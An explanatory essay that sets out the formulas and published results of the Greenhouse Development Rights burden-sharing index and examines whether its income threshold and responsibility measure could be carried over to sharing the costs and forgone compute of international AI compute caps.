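# The Greenhouse Development Rights index and the sharing of burdens under AI limits

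## What is the Greenhouse Development Rights index, and why consider it for AI?

The Greenhouse Development Rights (GDR) framework is a proposal for dividing the cost of climate protection among countries. Its Responsibility and Capacity Index gives each country a percentage of the global bill. The percentage grows with a country's capacity (the income its people have beyond what they need to escape poverty) and its responsibility (its people's past greenhouse gas emissions, not counting those tied to income below that level). Paul Baer and Tom Athanasiou of the climate-justice group EcoEquity developed the framework with Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict of the Stockholm Environment Institute. They published it in 2007 and revised it in 2008.

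Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed international limits on AI development, some of them borrowing openly from climate policy. Such limits would cost money and prevent some countries from building AI systems they would otherwise have built. The proposals are mostly vague about how these burdens should be shared. The GDR index is a detailed method for sharing the burdens of climate policy, so it is reasonable to ask whether it could also be used for AI.

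### A small budget and a poor majority

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so any limit on warming also limits how much humanity can still emit. This amount is called the remaining carbon budget. *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World* (Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha, 2007) argued for a path that would give a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Global emissions would peak in 2015 and then fall by 6 percent a year, to 80 percent below their 1990 level by 2050. Rich countries had already used most of the carbon budget. Even if they had stopped emitting overnight, developing countries would still have had to cut their own emissions quickly while many of their people remained poor, yet countries usually escape poverty by burning more fossil fuel per person.

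Baer and colleagues thought this explained why climate talks had stalled. Negotiators from the South feared that a strict agreement would leave their countries with the costs and permanently hold back their development. Voters in the North were unwilling to pay much, especially if the money went abroad.

Under the United Nations climate convention of 1992, states should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". According to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog (2024), this principle means that all states are responsible, but some have contributed more to the problem and are better able to act. The convention contains no formula for applying the principle. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for a list of industrialised countries. Such a list cannot show how much one listed country owes relative to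 another, and it goes out of date as economies grow.

The GDR index was meant to replace the list with numbers. The Greenhouse Development Rights website describes the method as turning three principles of the convention into measurable quantities: precaution, differentiated responsibility and the right to sustainable development. The last principle shapes the index most. The index treats development as something owed to individual people and sets a development threshold at a personal income of $9,000 a year at purchasing power parity (a conversion that allows for differences in local prices). That was slightly above the world average income of about $8,500. The whole bill is shared among people above the threshold, wherever they live, and those below it owe nothing.

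The framework exempts poor people, and exempts poor countries only to the extent that poor people live in them. A software engineer in Bangalore on $30,000 a year adds to India's obligation, while a farm labourer in Mississippi on $8,000 adds nothing to that of the United States, a difference that national averages would hide. In the 2007 figures, India had 17 percent of the world's population and 0.3 percent of the burden. China had 20.4 percent of the population and 7 percent of the burden, and the United States had 4.7 percent and 34.3 percent. If the climate programme cost 1 percent of gross world product, people above the threshold would pay an average of $780 a year in the United States, $142 in China and $51 in India.

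Baer and colleagues defended this as both realistic and just, because they thought poor countries would never join an emergency programme that threatened their development. They did not present their percentages as the only correct ones, and the Greenhouse Development Rights project later built a public calculator in which users choose their own settings and see the results for any country. Baer and colleagues share credit for the basic idea with Kirk Smith, who published a similar index with Joel Swisher and Dilip Ahuja in 1993.

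### What an AI limit is, and why it is usually a limit on compute

An AI limit is a rule that stops developers from building or running AI systems beyond some point. Ideally the rule would limit what a system can do or the harm it might cause, but both are hard to measure, especially before the system exists. Most proposals therefore limit compute, which means either the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) or the stock of chips that can perform them.

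*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard case for this choice. Developers make AI out of data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects. Training an advanced model takes thousands of them in a large data centre that uses a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can deny chips to particular users, and the operations chips perform can be counted and reported. A handful of firms control several key steps in making chips. Compute is also loosely related to capability, since models generally improve as developers use more of it in training.

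The limits themselves come in several forms:

- A training cap forbids any single training run, the process by which a developer fits a model to data, above a stated number of operations.
- A cap on total use restricts how many operations a developer may perform in a given period, or how much hardware it may hold. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines both variants.
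- Chip controls restrict who may buy or make the hardware. The United States tightened its export rules for advanced chips repeatedly between 2022 and 2024, chiefly to slow China, and has since begun to loosen them.
- A permit scheme fixes a total for everyone and lets developers trade the right to use part of it.

The compute thresholds in these proposals are low by current standards. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that regulation would begin at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 to single out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and an order by President Biden required reports above 10^26. The largest training runs were approaching 10^27 by the start of 2026.

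Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed cap allows more capability every year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* adds that compute caps alone probably would not slow the discovery of such algorithms dramatically. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a limit on large-scale compute would miss small specialised models with dangerous abilities. Compute is a less reliable measure of harm than carbon, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it and for whatever purpose. Any index that applies the arithmetic of emissions to compute would share this weakness.

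### Proposals that invite the comparison

The most direct proposal for a cap is the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which Scholefield and colleagues credit to both Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. States would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21, and a yearly conference in Geneva would review the 10^24 limit. The same cap applies to every state. The draft asks the parties only to work "in good-faith" towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, and it has no rule on who pays for enforcement.

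A newer draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superhuman AI to end in catastrophe, is far more detailed. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it also prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. By 2025, about 30 models had exceeded ten times that limit, starting with GPT-4. States would move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, into monitored facilities. The United States and China would sign first and run the agreement through a council that decides unanimously, and other countries would join later.

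A uniform cap of this sort may need a burden-sharing index because it also affects countries that have nothing to stop. Only countries whose firms could train above the line have to stop anything, and nearly all of those firms are in a few rich countries and China. The remaining countries give up the prospect of ever building such systems themselves, and they may lose the use of systems that others would have built. Their position resembles that of a poor country in 2007 that had hardly begun to emit when the budget ran out. Governments have noticed this, and *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan backed calls to pace frontier AI in September 2026 but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

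Permit schemes raise the question of shares more openly, because somebody has to hand out the permits. Christoph's February 2026 article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes that a regulator cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and have developers obtain tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier, so that a developer with weak safeguards needs more permits than a careful one for the same run. Revenue from permit auctions could pay for audits and testing capacity in countries that lack them. The article does not work out how much each country should receive or contribute. Christoph also warns that "Compute is not harm", so the carbon analogy should not be pushed too far.

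*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) aims instead to lower energy use and give small companies and academics a better chance. Its cap covers inference (running finished models for users) but not training. Companies would receive free allowances, with more going to those that already do more computing, to keep them from moving abroad. This reverses the principle of the GDR index, which assigns a greater obligation to countries with higher past emissions.

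A separate group of texts asks for differentiated duties in AI without saying what the duties would amount to:

- Ray (2021), in *Common but Different Futures*, urged developing countries to explore the climate principle for AI, but with regard to the emissions that AI causes.
- Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reports on two networks of civil society groups that want "common but differentiated responsibilities" to inform international AI cooperation generally. Their demands include support for locally led AI infrastructure in the South and a global facility for public compute.
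- *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) points to the Kyoto Protocol as a major example of international law that takes account of a country's level of development.

These texts mostly concern access to AI and its side effects, and hardly cover the risk that frontier systems pose to everyone, which compute caps are meant to address. The cap proposals do address that risk but contain little about shares. As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply the Responsibility and Capacity Index to AI. Anyone building an AI version would therefore have to choose each of its parts, starting with what replaces emissions.

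There is also no global cap for the index to divide, since no international agreement limits the compute that AI developers may use. In September 2026, Turkey's president was still urging governments to move faster towards a first UN convention on AI. The limits that exist are national, though their effects can cross borders. When the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. The American decision therefore also burdened users in other countries.

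Most poorer states have very little frontier compute, which weakens the case for using an index for AI. A climate agreement without the large developing countries would fail within years because their emissions are large and growing, but an AI cap could begin with two signatures, as MIRI proposes. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) gives the main reply, that a regime has to be global to be effective, partly because bad actors can move to places the rules don't cover. This reply becomes stronger as chips spread and as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. For the first few years of a cap, though, the consent of poorer states may be more a matter of fairness than of necessity.

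### Money and forgone compute

The index gives each country a percentage share of a total burden, and for AI there are two candidates for that burden. The first is the financial cost of inspectors, monitored data centres and safety research, and perhaps of what GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes as efforts to speed up international access to AI's benefits. The second is forgone compute, the difference between what a country's developers would have used without a limit (the baseline) and what they can use under it.

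The GDR framework was designed for effort-sharing, which divides up a burden. Resource-sharing instead divides up the atmosphere itself. Paulus, Pham and colleagues (2026) use resource-sharing when they calculate each country's fair share of the remaining carbon budget from equal cumulative emissions per person. The two are easy to confuse, but a 30 percent share is a large obligation under effort-sharing and a large allocation of permits under resource-sharing.

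Suppose that developers worldwide would use 100 units of frontier compute next year and a treaty allows 60, so 40 units must be cut. A wealthy country with almost no AI industry and an index share of 5 percent would owe a cut of two units, but its developers were only going to use half a unit. In the climate framework, such a country would pay for the rest of its cuts abroad, often in poorer countries, and the payments would help those countries develop cleanly. With compute, the remaining cuts could be made mainly in the United States and China. The wealthy country would therefore end up paying the countries that lead in AI to slow down, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those who cause a risk should pay to reduce it.

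A permit market would at least put a price on the exchange. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company weighs better performance against the running cost *a* of each operation. Without a cap it uses (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) operations, where *k* describes how quickly errors shrink as computing grows. A permit price *b* per operation reduces this to (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). If *k* is 1, a permit price equal to the running cost cuts use by about 29 percent. One forgone operation is then worth *b* to the company, and a government could use that price to convert a debt in compute into a debt in dollars.

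Governments may not accept that rate of exchange. In the model, compute is worth what it earns a company, but a state that expects AI to decide its military position will want far more than lost profit for its compute, and may refuse to sell. Money is the easier burden to divide because every state has some. Giving up compute is closer to the purpose of a cap, but only a few states have much to give up.

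## How does the index turn income and emissions into national shares?

The shares are calculated the same way whether the burden is money or forgone compute. The calculation uses each country's population, average income per person, cumulative emissions per person, and Gini coefficient (a measure of income inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same and 1 when one person earns everything). These give estimates of the country's capacity and responsibility, which a formula combines into a single figure. The country's share of the burden is its figure divided by the world total.

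Baer and colleagues calculated the index in 2007 for 158 countries with about 99.7 percent of the world's population. They used incomes for 2005 and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement for 1990 to 2005, leaving out deforestation and other gases. When they couldn't find a published Gini coefficient for a country, they guessed one from similar countries.

### Where the threshold comes from

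The development threshold starts from a poverty line. Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues based theirs on work by the economist Lant Pritchett, who estimated that people typically reach basic development goals, such as finishing primary school, at an income of $15 a day in 2000 prices. They rejected the usual lines of $1 and $2 a day because people with several times that income still face malnutrition, high infant mortality and poor schooling. The revised 2008 edition of *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* converts Pritchett's figure to $16.30 a day in 2005 prices, or $5,944 a year. Both editions round it to $6,000.

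The index then adds a margin to the poverty line, on the grounds that a dignified life takes more than an escape from poverty. The 2007 edition added 50 percent, which gave $9,000, and the 2008 edition added 25 percent, which gave $7,500, or about $20 a day. Both editions call the margin somewhat arbitrary and defend it by pointing to income tax allowances and welfare rules that treat people a little above the poverty line as still needing protection. These precedents can't settle the size of the margin, since they are used to support two different ones. The 2008 edition supports its lower figure better by noting that $7,500 is close to where other analysts placed the bottom of the middle class in China (about 25,000 yuan a year) and India (about 100,000 rupees).

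### From income to capacity

Only income above the threshold counts towards capacity, so if the threshold is $9,000, a person on $15,000 adds $6,000 to their country's capacity. Calculating the national total requires knowing how many people earn each income, and many countries have no good data on that. Baer and colleagues therefore assume that incomes follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of incomes form a bell curve and the incomes themselves cluster at the lower end, with a long tail of high earners. Average income *ȳ* and the Gini coefficient *G* are enough to determine the whole curve.

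The Gini coefficient determines the width of the bell curve, σ:

σ = √2 · N⁻¹((1 + *G*)/2)

Here N(*x*) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and N⁻¹ is the same function in reverse. With a threshold of *T*, average capacity per person is then

*ȳ* · N(*d*₁) − *T* · N(*d*₂)

where *d*₁ = [ln(*ȳ*/*T*) + σ²/2]/σ and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − σ.

N(*d*₂) is the fraction of people who earn more than the threshold, and N(*d*₁) is the fraction of national income that those people receive. The formula subtracts the exempt amount, *T*, for each of these people from their total income. It has a similar form to the Black–Scholes formula for a call option, which also pays only the excess over a fixed level.

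With the 2005 data and a threshold of $9,000, the calculation for China and the United States goes as follows:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average income, *ȳ* | $6,920 | $41,565 |
| Gini coefficient, *G* | 0.449 | 0.464 |
| σ | 0.843 | 0.875 |
| *d*₁ | 0.110 | 2.186 |
| *d*₂ | −0.733 | 1.311 |
| People above the threshold, N(*d*₂) | 23% | 90% |
| Income those people receive, N(*d*₁) | 54% | 99% |
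| Capacity per person | $1,680 | $32,800 |
| Capacity as a share of income | 24% | 79% |
| Population | 1,312 million | 301 million |
| National capacity | $2.2 trillion | $9.9 trillion |

World capacity was $31 trillion, of which China had 7.1 percent and the United States 31.8 percent. China's share of world income was 14.7 percent, about twice its share of capacity, because about three-quarters of Chinese income was exempt, compared with about a fifth of American income.

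The log-normal curve is a convenient approximation that fits worst at the extremes, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. Countries usually have more very high incomes than the curve predicts, so the method probably understates capacity somewhat, especially where a few people hold much of the wealth.

### What inequality does to a country's share

Two countries with the same average income can have very different capacities. Baer and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary countries of one million people each, where the average income is $5,000. In Fairland, everyone earns exactly $5,000. In Unfairland, 98 percent of people earn $3,000 and the other 2 percent earn $103,000. Fairland has no capacity, since nobody reaches the $9,000 threshold. In Unfairland, 20,000 people each earn $94,000 above the threshold, so the country's capacity is $1.88 billion, or 38 percent of its national income.

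Belarus and Namibia had similar average incomes in 2005, at $7,922 and $7,634, but income was much more unequal in Namibia, where the Gini coefficient was 0.739, against 0.238 in Belarus. A larger share of people were above the threshold in Belarus (30 percent, against 18 percent in Namibia), but most of them were only just above it. Capacity was 12 percent of income in Belarus and 54 percent in Namibia, or roughly $960 and $4,100 per person.

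One might object that Unfairland is also the needier country, because most of its people are poorer than anyone in Fairland. Baer and colleagues reply that Unfairland's rich minority should pay the country's bill, and that the poor lose nothing if the rich do pay. Whether the rich pay depends on Unfairland's government. The 2008 edition concedes that no treaty can force a state to divide its bill among its citizens this way, though it calls passing the cost to people below the threshold "sharply contrary to the spirit" of the framework. If Unfairland's government raised the money with a tax on bread, the index would have increased the burden on poor people because their country was unequal.

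### From emissions to responsibility

Responsibility counts emissions from 1990 onwards in both editions, on the argument that people produced most earlier emissions without knowing the harm. The next step is to work out which of a country's emissions correspond to income above the threshold. National statistics do not record this, so Baer and colleagues assume that emissions within a country are proportional to income, meaning that a person with twice the average income has twice the average emissions.

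This assumption makes the mathematics very simple. Let *E* be a country's cumulative emissions per person. Someone with income *y* has emissions of *E* · *y*/*ȳ*, and someone exactly at the threshold has *E* · *T*/*ȳ*, which is the exempt amount. The difference is

(*E*/*ȳ*) · (*y* − *T*)

The second bracket is that person's capacity. Adding up everyone above the threshold gives

responsibility = capacity × emissions per dollar of income

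In 2005 the United States had cumulative emissions of 80.4 tonnes of carbon per person, or 1.93 kilograms for each dollar of annual income. China had 10.7 tonnes per person, or 1.55 kilograms per dollar. Multiplying these emissions per dollar by each country's capacity per person gives a responsibility of about 63.5 tonnes per American and 2.6 tonnes per Chinese person. The national totals were 19.1 billion tonnes for the United States, or 37.0 percent of the world's responsibility, and 3.4 billion tonnes for China, or 6.6 percent.

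A country's share of responsibility is its share of capacity, adjusted only for how much carbon its economy emits per dollar. The United States emitted about 16 percent more per dollar than the world average (weighting countries by capacity), so its 31.8 percent share of capacity becomes a 37.0 percent share of responsibility. China emitted about 7 percent less per dollar than the average, so its share falls from 7.1 to 6.6 percent.

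The formula exempts the emissions that go with $9,000 of income in a given country. Baer and colleagues describe this as protecting "survival emissions", such as those from cooking and heating, but the amount exempted per person varies by country. Between 1990 and 2005 it was about 8 tonnes of carbon in Sweden, 14 in China, 17 in the United States and 43 in Russia. People above the threshold in a carbon-heavy economy have more of their emissions excused, although more emissions are also counted against them for each dollar above it.

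Baer and colleagues call proportionality a simplifying assumption and mention studies that estimated emissions by income class in the United States, China and India. If poorer households spend a larger share of their income on fuel than richer ones, more emissions belong below the threshold than the method assumes, and the method overstates responsibility. Because this would happen in most countries, the national shares would change less than the totals.

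### Combining the two, in 2007 and 2008

The 2007 edition multiplies responsibility *R* by capacity *C*, after raising each to a power:

index = *R*^0.4 · *C*^0.6

The two powers add up to 1. Capacity has the larger one because Baer and colleagues thought it less fair to charge a poor country more for having high emissions than to charge a rich country more despite its low ones. Since responsibility is capacity times emissions per dollar, the formula is equivalent to

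index = *C* · (*E*/*ȳ*)^0.4

A dollar above the threshold therefore counted about 9 percent more in the United States than in China, although American emissions per dollar were 25 percent higher. Entering the percentage shares into the formula gives 33.8 for the United States and 6.9 for China. The figures for all countries add up to slightly less than 100, and scaling them up to total 100 gives the published shares of 34.3 and 7.0 percent.

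Within one country, the index works like a flat tax on income above the threshold. The 2007 edition gives the example of two people in the same country who earn $15,000 and $20,000. The first is $6,000 above the threshold and scores 379, while the second is $11,000 above it and scores 694. Their scores are proportional to their income above the threshold.

In 2008 Baer and colleagues replaced the product with a weighted sum, in which *R* and *C* are a country's percentage shares of world responsibility and capacity:

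index = 0.5 · *R* + 0.5 · *C*

In 2010 the United States had 36.4 percent of responsibility and 29.7 percent of capacity, so its share of the burden was the average, 33.1 percent. The index's developers switched from a product to this sum because, they said, it is simpler and treats outliers more reasonably. A product pulls a country's share towards the lower of its two figures. Russia had 4.3 percent of responsibility in the 2005 data but only 1.5 percent of capacity, so the product gave it 2.3 percent of the burden, where an equal-weighted sum would have given it 2.9 percent. A country with no responsibility owes nothing under the product, however rich it is, but owes half its capacity share under the sum. This difference hardly matters for carbon, which every rich country has emitted, but it could matter a great deal for AI, since many rich countries have trained no frontier models.

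Another advantage of the weighted sum is that a group of countries gets the same share whether its members are added up or treated as one country, so countries cannot change their combined share by joining together. Baer and colleagues said in 2007 that a region's index equals the total for the countries in it, but under the product this is exactly true only if those countries all have the same emissions per dollar. The product gives the European Union 26.6 percent when the member states are added up and about 26.9 percent when it is treated as one country.

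For most countries the new formula made little difference. On the 2005 data, equal weights and a sum would have given the United States 34.4 percent and China about 6.9. Other revisions had larger effects, as these published shares show:

| Share of the global burden (%) | 2007 edition, 2005 data | 2008 edition, for 2010 | for 2020 | for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.3 | 33.1 | 29.1 | 25.5 |
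| European Union (27 members) | 26.6 | 25.7 | 22.9 | 19.6 |
| Japan | 8.1 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| China | 7.0 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| Russia | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Brazil | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| India | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

China's share fell from 7.0 to 5.5 percent even though its economy was growing quickly and a lower threshold should have raised its share. The main cause was probably a revision of the data. Just after the 2007 edition came out, the World Bank published new estimates of purchasing power parity, which showed that earlier figures had greatly overstated incomes in developing countries. The 2007 edition put China's average income at $6,920 in 2005, while the 2008 edition projected only $5,899 for 2010. This revision seems to have cut China's share by more than a fifth, which suggests that the decimal places should be read cautiously.

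The columns for 2020 and 2030 reflect another change. The 2007 edition calculated each share once, from current data. In 2008 Baer and colleagues recalculated the shares for every year, using projections from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of 2007. The threshold stays at $7,500 while projected incomes grow, so more Chinese people cross it every year and China's share nearly triples in two decades. American capacity also keeps growing, but capacity elsewhere grows faster, so the American share falls by almost a quarter. A country's obligation can therefore grow from small to large without anyone renegotiating a list.

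The 2008 edition also translates the shares into what an individual might pay if governments passed on the cost in proportion to the index. If the climate programme cost 1 percent of gross world product in 2020, an American on $30,000 would pay $395 a year and a Swede on the same income $177. The threshold is also the same for both, so the whole difference comes from Sweden's much lower emissions per dollar. The Swede benefits from the country's clean economy regardless of personal habits, because the method attributes emissions to people only through their income.

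### Which choices matter most

Baer and colleagues tested the 2007 results by raising and lowering the threshold by a third. They then returned it to $9,000 and changed the weights. The weight in the table is the exponent on capacity, and the exponent on responsibility is one minus that weight.

| Share of the global burden (%) | Main case ($9,000, weight 0.6) | Threshold $6,000 | Threshold $12,000 | Capacity weight 0.8 | Capacity weight 0.4 |
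|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.3 | 31.1 | 37.2 | 33.1 | 35.4 |
| European Union | 26.6 | 25.7 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 25.4 |
| China | 7.0 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Russia | 2.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| India | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| All low-income countries | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

They concluded that the threshold generally matters much more than the weights. China's share, for example, ranges from 5.6 to 9.0 percent as the threshold changes, but only from 6.9 to 7.1 percent as the weights change.

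China's share is more sensitive to the income threshold than to the weights. Many Chinese people earned between $6,000 and $9,000 in 2005, so lowering the threshold from $9,000 to $6,000 raises the proportion of the population above it from 23 to 40 percent and increases Chinese capacity by about 55 percent. American capacity grows by less than 9 percent, because most Americans earned far more than $9,000. The weights only determine how much a country's emissions per dollar should count. China was close to the world average on that measure, so changing the weights barely affects its share.

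Baer and colleagues name Russia as the notable exception, because its emissions per dollar were almost three times the average. Their figures show another exception in the European Union, where the share moves by 2.4 points across the range of weights but only 1.1 points across the range of thresholds. A higher threshold shifts some of the burden from poorer countries to Europe and some from Europe to the United States, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

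In relative terms, poor countries are the most sensitive to the threshold. Lowering it to $6,000 raises India's bill by about 150 percent and reduces the American bill by about 10 percent. If the programme costs 1 percent of gross world product, India's increase is only $3 billion a year, while the American reduction is $20 billion. Negotiators for India and the United States could both reasonably regard the threshold as the most important setting to contest.

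These tests varied only the threshold and the weights. They kept the 1990 start date and the assumption that emissions are proportional to income. The finding that the weights hardly matter depends on that assumption and on most large economies having fairly similar emissions per dollar. It would not hold for a measure of responsibility that varies widely between countries with similar incomes.

### What the later Calculator added

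The project's calculator began in 2008 as a simple online tool for changing the threshold and the weights, and the same group later developed it into the Climate Equity Reference Calculator. *Calculations for the Climate Equity Reference Calculator (CERc)* (Kemp-Benedict, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2018) sets out its formulas. According to Holz and Kemp-Benedict, the software is the only official version of the framework. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) lists three main settings in *The Climate Equity Reference Calculator*: the weights, the start date for responsibility and the "level of progressivity", meaning how much more heavily high incomes count than moderate ones.

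Baer and colleagues had criticized their own formula for its flat rate, under which a person's millionth dollar counts no more than their ten-thousandth. They thought many people would find this unfair. The Calculator can be made progressive with a luxury threshold, a second, higher income line above which income counts more heavily than it does just above the development threshold.

Under the log-normal formula, with the 2005 data and a luxury threshold of $50,000, about 35 percent of American capacity comes from income above the threshold, compared with only about 3 percent of Chinese capacity and almost none of India's. Giving that income extra weight would therefore shift the burden towards the United States. This rough estimate relies on the upper tail of the curve, where the log-normal assumption is weakest, but the gap between the countries is too wide for that to reverse the result.

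An earlier start date also moves the burden towards countries that industrialised early, but only through responsibility, because capacity depends on current income. If responsibility has a weight of one half, a change in a country's historical emissions affects its final share half as much as it would if the index used responsibility alone.

These settings can be combined into profiles. Greenhouse Development Rights' *Climatefairshares.org* (2014) describes a website by Friends of the Earth and the Jubilee South campaign in Asia and the Pacific that offered a single "high equity" profile. The profile used a start date of 1850, a luxury threshold of $50,000 and equal weights for responsibility and capacity. Campaigners could present the results as a country's fair share without asking visitors to choose any settings.

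The original index assigns emissions to the country where the fuel is burned. SEI's *The Climate Equity Reference Calculator and Pledge Scorecard* mentions a further setting that assigns them to the country that consumes the goods instead. Baer and colleagues had already noted that this could matter a great deal for exporters. They cite an estimate that in 2005 the emissions from making China's exports exceeded those from making its imports by 17.8 percent of China's domestic total, a difference larger than France's domestic emissions.

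## Does the development threshold make sense for AI limits?

The climate index uses a single income threshold to exempt poor people's income from payment, exempt emissions from basic consumption, and protect a right to develop. One threshold can serve all three purposes because poor people earn little, emit something and need more energy. Their relation to AI is different, so AI limits need a separate test for each purpose.

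### Exempting income from payment

Baer and colleagues defend the income exemption by comparing it to income tax. They argue that a government that has to take a dollar should take it from someone who will give up a luxury rather than a necessity. This argument doesn't depend on carbon and applies equally to the cost of inspecting data centres, so the exemption carries over to AI whenever the burden is money.

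Suppose enforcing a cap costs $10 billion a year. If countries paid in proportion to their total income in 2005, India would owe $610 million, China about $1.5 billion and the United States about $2 billion. If they paid in proportion to capacity, India's bill would fall to about $40 million and China's to about $700 million, while the United States' would rise to about $3.2 billion.

The sums at stake for poor people would probably be smaller than in climate policy. Baer and colleagues were dividing a cost of at least 1 percent of gross world product, or $617 billion in 2005, and stressed that fair shares matter more as the total rises. Inspectors and monitored data centres should cost far less than rebuilding the world's energy supply.

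The exemption also covers only what people pay into the common fund. A cap could make AI services more expensive or remove some of them, which would affect a farmer who gets crop advice from a chatbot, whatever the farmer's income. The 2008 edition set out to spare poor people both the "costs and constraints" of the climate crisis, but for AI the income exemption addresses only the costs.

### Exempting compute as if it were emissions

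The climate index leaves survival emissions out of its measure of responsibility. Baer and colleagues refuse, for example, to treat methane from subsistence rice farming like carbon dioxide from jet travel. The distinction makes sense because poor people emit greenhouse gases when they cook, heat their homes and take buses.

People below the development threshold do not train frontier models. Companies do most of the training, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that private owners held about 85 percent of AI supercomputers in 2025. In March 2025, the United States hosted around 75 percent of global AI supercomputer performance, and China around 15 percent. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on a database of notable models, shows the two countries accounting for nearly all estimated frontier training compute. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) count about 260 data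 centres in all of Africa, less than 6 percent of the American total. Poorer states therefore have very little frontier compute to exempt.

Copying the rule anyway would change the result a great deal, mostly to China's benefit. Under the climate formula, a country's responsibility equals its total emissions multiplied by the fraction of national income that lies above the threshold. With compute in place of emissions, the calculation looks like this:

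| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI supercomputer performance, March 2025 (%) | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 |
| Fraction of income above $9,000, 2005 | 0.79 | 0.24 | |
| Compute that would count | 59 | 3.6 | about 16 to 1 |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of anyone's present share, because it combines 2005 incomes with 2025 hardware and uses the location of machines as a proxy for who trained the models. China's fraction has also risen since 2005. The 2008 edition, with its lower threshold, already put it at about 30 percent for 2010. If it were 60 percent today and the American fraction had not changed, the ratio would be about 6.6 to 1. The distortion shrinks as China grows richer, but it lasts until the two fractions are equal.

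The same developers trained the models in every row of the table. Applying the same two fractions to the climate data widens the American lead by the same factor, from 1.7 to 1 in cumulative emissions to 5.6 to 1 in responsibility. Baer and colleagues can defend that adjustment because hundreds of millions of poor Chinese people produced part of China's emissions, but poor households don't contribute to a Chinese laboratory's training run in the same way.

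The rule would also treat identical training runs differently. A run of 10^26 FLOP would count as 7.9 × 10^25 in the United States, 2.4 × 10^25 in China and 3.4 × 10^24 in India, where only 3.4 percent of income lay above the threshold in 2005. The resulting model would be equally dangerous in all three countries. If the index assigned compute to the country where the hardware stands, an American company could cut the counted amount by 96 percent by moving its next run to India. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that some AI supercomputers already belong to owners with headquarters in another country.

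The weight of past training runs would also change over time, because the 2007 formula applies current incomes to the whole cumulative record. A model from 2024 would count for more in 2034 if its country had become richer by then.

Baer and colleagues did not want wealthy people to "hide behind the poor" in their own countries. Exempting compute in proportion to income would let AI companies do that. An AI version of the index should count frontier compute in full and apply the threshold only to capacity.

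The answer would be less simple if the index also counted the compute used to run finished models. *The Next Great Divergence*, a report from the United Nations Development Programme, puts the number of AI users at 1.2 billion, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. A nurse who checks a dose or a pupil who works through fractions with a chatbot is using compute for something closer to a basic need than a luxury. There would be a case for exempting such use, but a flat allowance per person would do this better than a fraction of the national total. The climate formula exempted about five times as much carbon per person in Russia as in Sweden, and there is no reason to repeat that disparity for AI.

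### Does development require AI?

Baer and colleagues define the right to develop as a right to a modest, dignified level of well-being, and explicitly not to economic growth. A climate limit threatens this right because poor people need much more energy, for example to cook with clean fuel and to pump and treat water, and the only proven way to supply it was to burn more fossil fuel. Baer and colleagues estimate that global emissions would roughly double if the poor majority used even half as much energy per person as the rich minority. An AI limit threatens the right in a comparable way only if poor countries need AI to develop and the limit would take away the AI they need.

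Several UN bodies come close to saying that poor countries need AI to develop. UNDP compares AI to industrialisation. In 1800 most countries were poor, life expectancy was below 40, and regions had almost no income gap between them, but by 1900 the industrial powers were far ahead. UNDP fears that AI could open a similar gap. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggests in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) that this could happen if AI displaces workers and erodes the advantage poor countries have in cheap labour. Access to AI also came up at a session of the UN's expert body on the right to development, alongside a proposed convention that would make that right inalienable (UN Geneva, 2025).

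The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) makes the most optimistic claim, that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. But it says governments would first have to close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions.

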